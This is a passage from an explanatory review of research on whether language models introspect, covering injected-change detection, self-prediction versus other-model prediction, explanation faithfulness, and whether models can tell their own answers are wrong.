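In a related test, models had to predict how strongly they would hold to a known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama-3-70B chose the correct one of three levels 46% of the time, while a classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50% of the time.

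A second design adds a vector to the hidden states and asks the model whether it detects a change, as Ferrara did with smaller models. Nothing in the text reveals the change, so the model needs information from its internal state to detect it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected some of the changes and rarely reported one in an unaltered run. But they also reported an internal change when the prompt told them to be obsessed with some topic. When Singh and colleagues offered both an internal change and a prompt instruction as options, the models could not reliably tell which had occurred, so they may only have detected that something was unusual. A model that rejects a wrong answer may similarly be reacting to an odd-looking number without recognising the error.

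An outside observer can also match a model's reports because it resembles the model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models to judge sentences that differed by a word or so, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. But the replies matched the probabilities of copies trained from different random starting points about as well, and no correlation between replies and probabilities exceeded 0.25.

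In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had models estimate temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. They propose defining introspection as a model learning about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider could otherwise just run a copy of the model.

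### Models that predict themselves better

The main evidence for privileged access comes from models predicting their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own replies without writing them, such as the second character or whether the reply would favour a short-term option. They also trained each model to predict the same kinds of properties of another model's replies.

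| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. But they did not compare near-identical models, so the advantage may arise only because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model.

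The advantage also disappeared on a task closer to error detection. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would change its answers, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

Two later studies found an advantage without special training. One of them, *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), reports that models predict their own outputs better on average than other models do (p = 0.021).

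In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models explain their answers, then measured how much the explanations helped an observer predict the models' answers to similar questions. A model's own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the observer's errors, compared with 28% to 33% for explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points was significant in all five families, but the other models' explanations provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

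In other comparisons, an outside model predicts a model's behaviour as well as the model itself does, or better. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to predict another model's behaviour did as well as that model did when trained on the same data. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received records of their own past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a different model that received the same records.

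*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts. It does not treat the advantage as evidence that models are aware of their own processing.

Even if a model clearly predicted its own behaviour better than other observers could, that would not show that it knows when it is wrong. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by silently working out its reply and then reading off the property it was asked about. On the apple problem, this method would let a model predict that it will answer $54 but not detect that $54 is wrong, because that depends on the facts about the apples.

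Self-simulation could still reveal uncertainty if the model found that it might give several different answers, but it can't expose an error the model makes consistently. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found signs of this limit in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. They trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On medical topics outside its training set, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with how consistently it chose one option (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was badly overconfident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

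### Whether knowing one is wrong requires privileged access

Knowing that one's answer is wrong does not require privileged access. Suppose a student answers $54, then rereads the question and notices that the 72 apples were the bad ones. The student now knows that the answer is wrong, even though a teacher could find the mistake in the same way.

Singh and colleagues require it for introspection, by which they mean a dedicated ability to inspect one's own internal states. They acknowledge weaker accounts, in which people know their own minds by making the same inferences they make about others, or decide whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. The student fits those accounts well.

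Singh and colleagues do not think privileged access is enough for introspection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. The rule would use inside information without representing anything about its own state.

If any competent reader can spot the error, a model that spots it is showing knowledge of arithmetic, and calling this self-knowledge adds nothing. A model that would reject $54 just as readily if another model had written it is using that knowledge to judge the answer. But the claim that a model knows its answer is wrong doesn't specify how it knows. For many purposes, such as deciding whether to send a bill, it matters only whether the model judges the answer to be wrong.

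Private information matters more when the text doesn't show whether an answer is wrong. If a student guesses the date of a battle, a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one. The student knows it was a guess, but a teacher who doesn't know the date can't tell. This may be why the advantage in *Masked by Consensus* appeared on factual questions and not in mathematics.

Any claim about privileged access has to specify what the observer knows, because an observer with the answer key can tell whether the model is wrong without the model's help.

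| Claim | If outside observers do as well as the model |
|---|---|
| The hidden states carry information about errors | It survives, but the information may also be in the text |
| The model can report that its answer is wrong | It survives if the reports track the answer and not just the question's difficulty |
| The model acts on the information | It survives, because public evidence can also guide behaviour |
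| The model can find the faulty step | It survives, because any careful reader could do the same |
| The model has information that outsiders lack | It has no support, although a tie doesn't disprove it |
| The model introspects in the strong sense | It has no support |
| The model is the best judge of its own answers | It fails |

The last claim can fail badly. For example, the models that Jin and colleagues tested on medical images accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. An engineer may therefore do better using a different model to check the answers. The high agreement between models limits the gain, since the second model will often be missing the same knowledge as the first.
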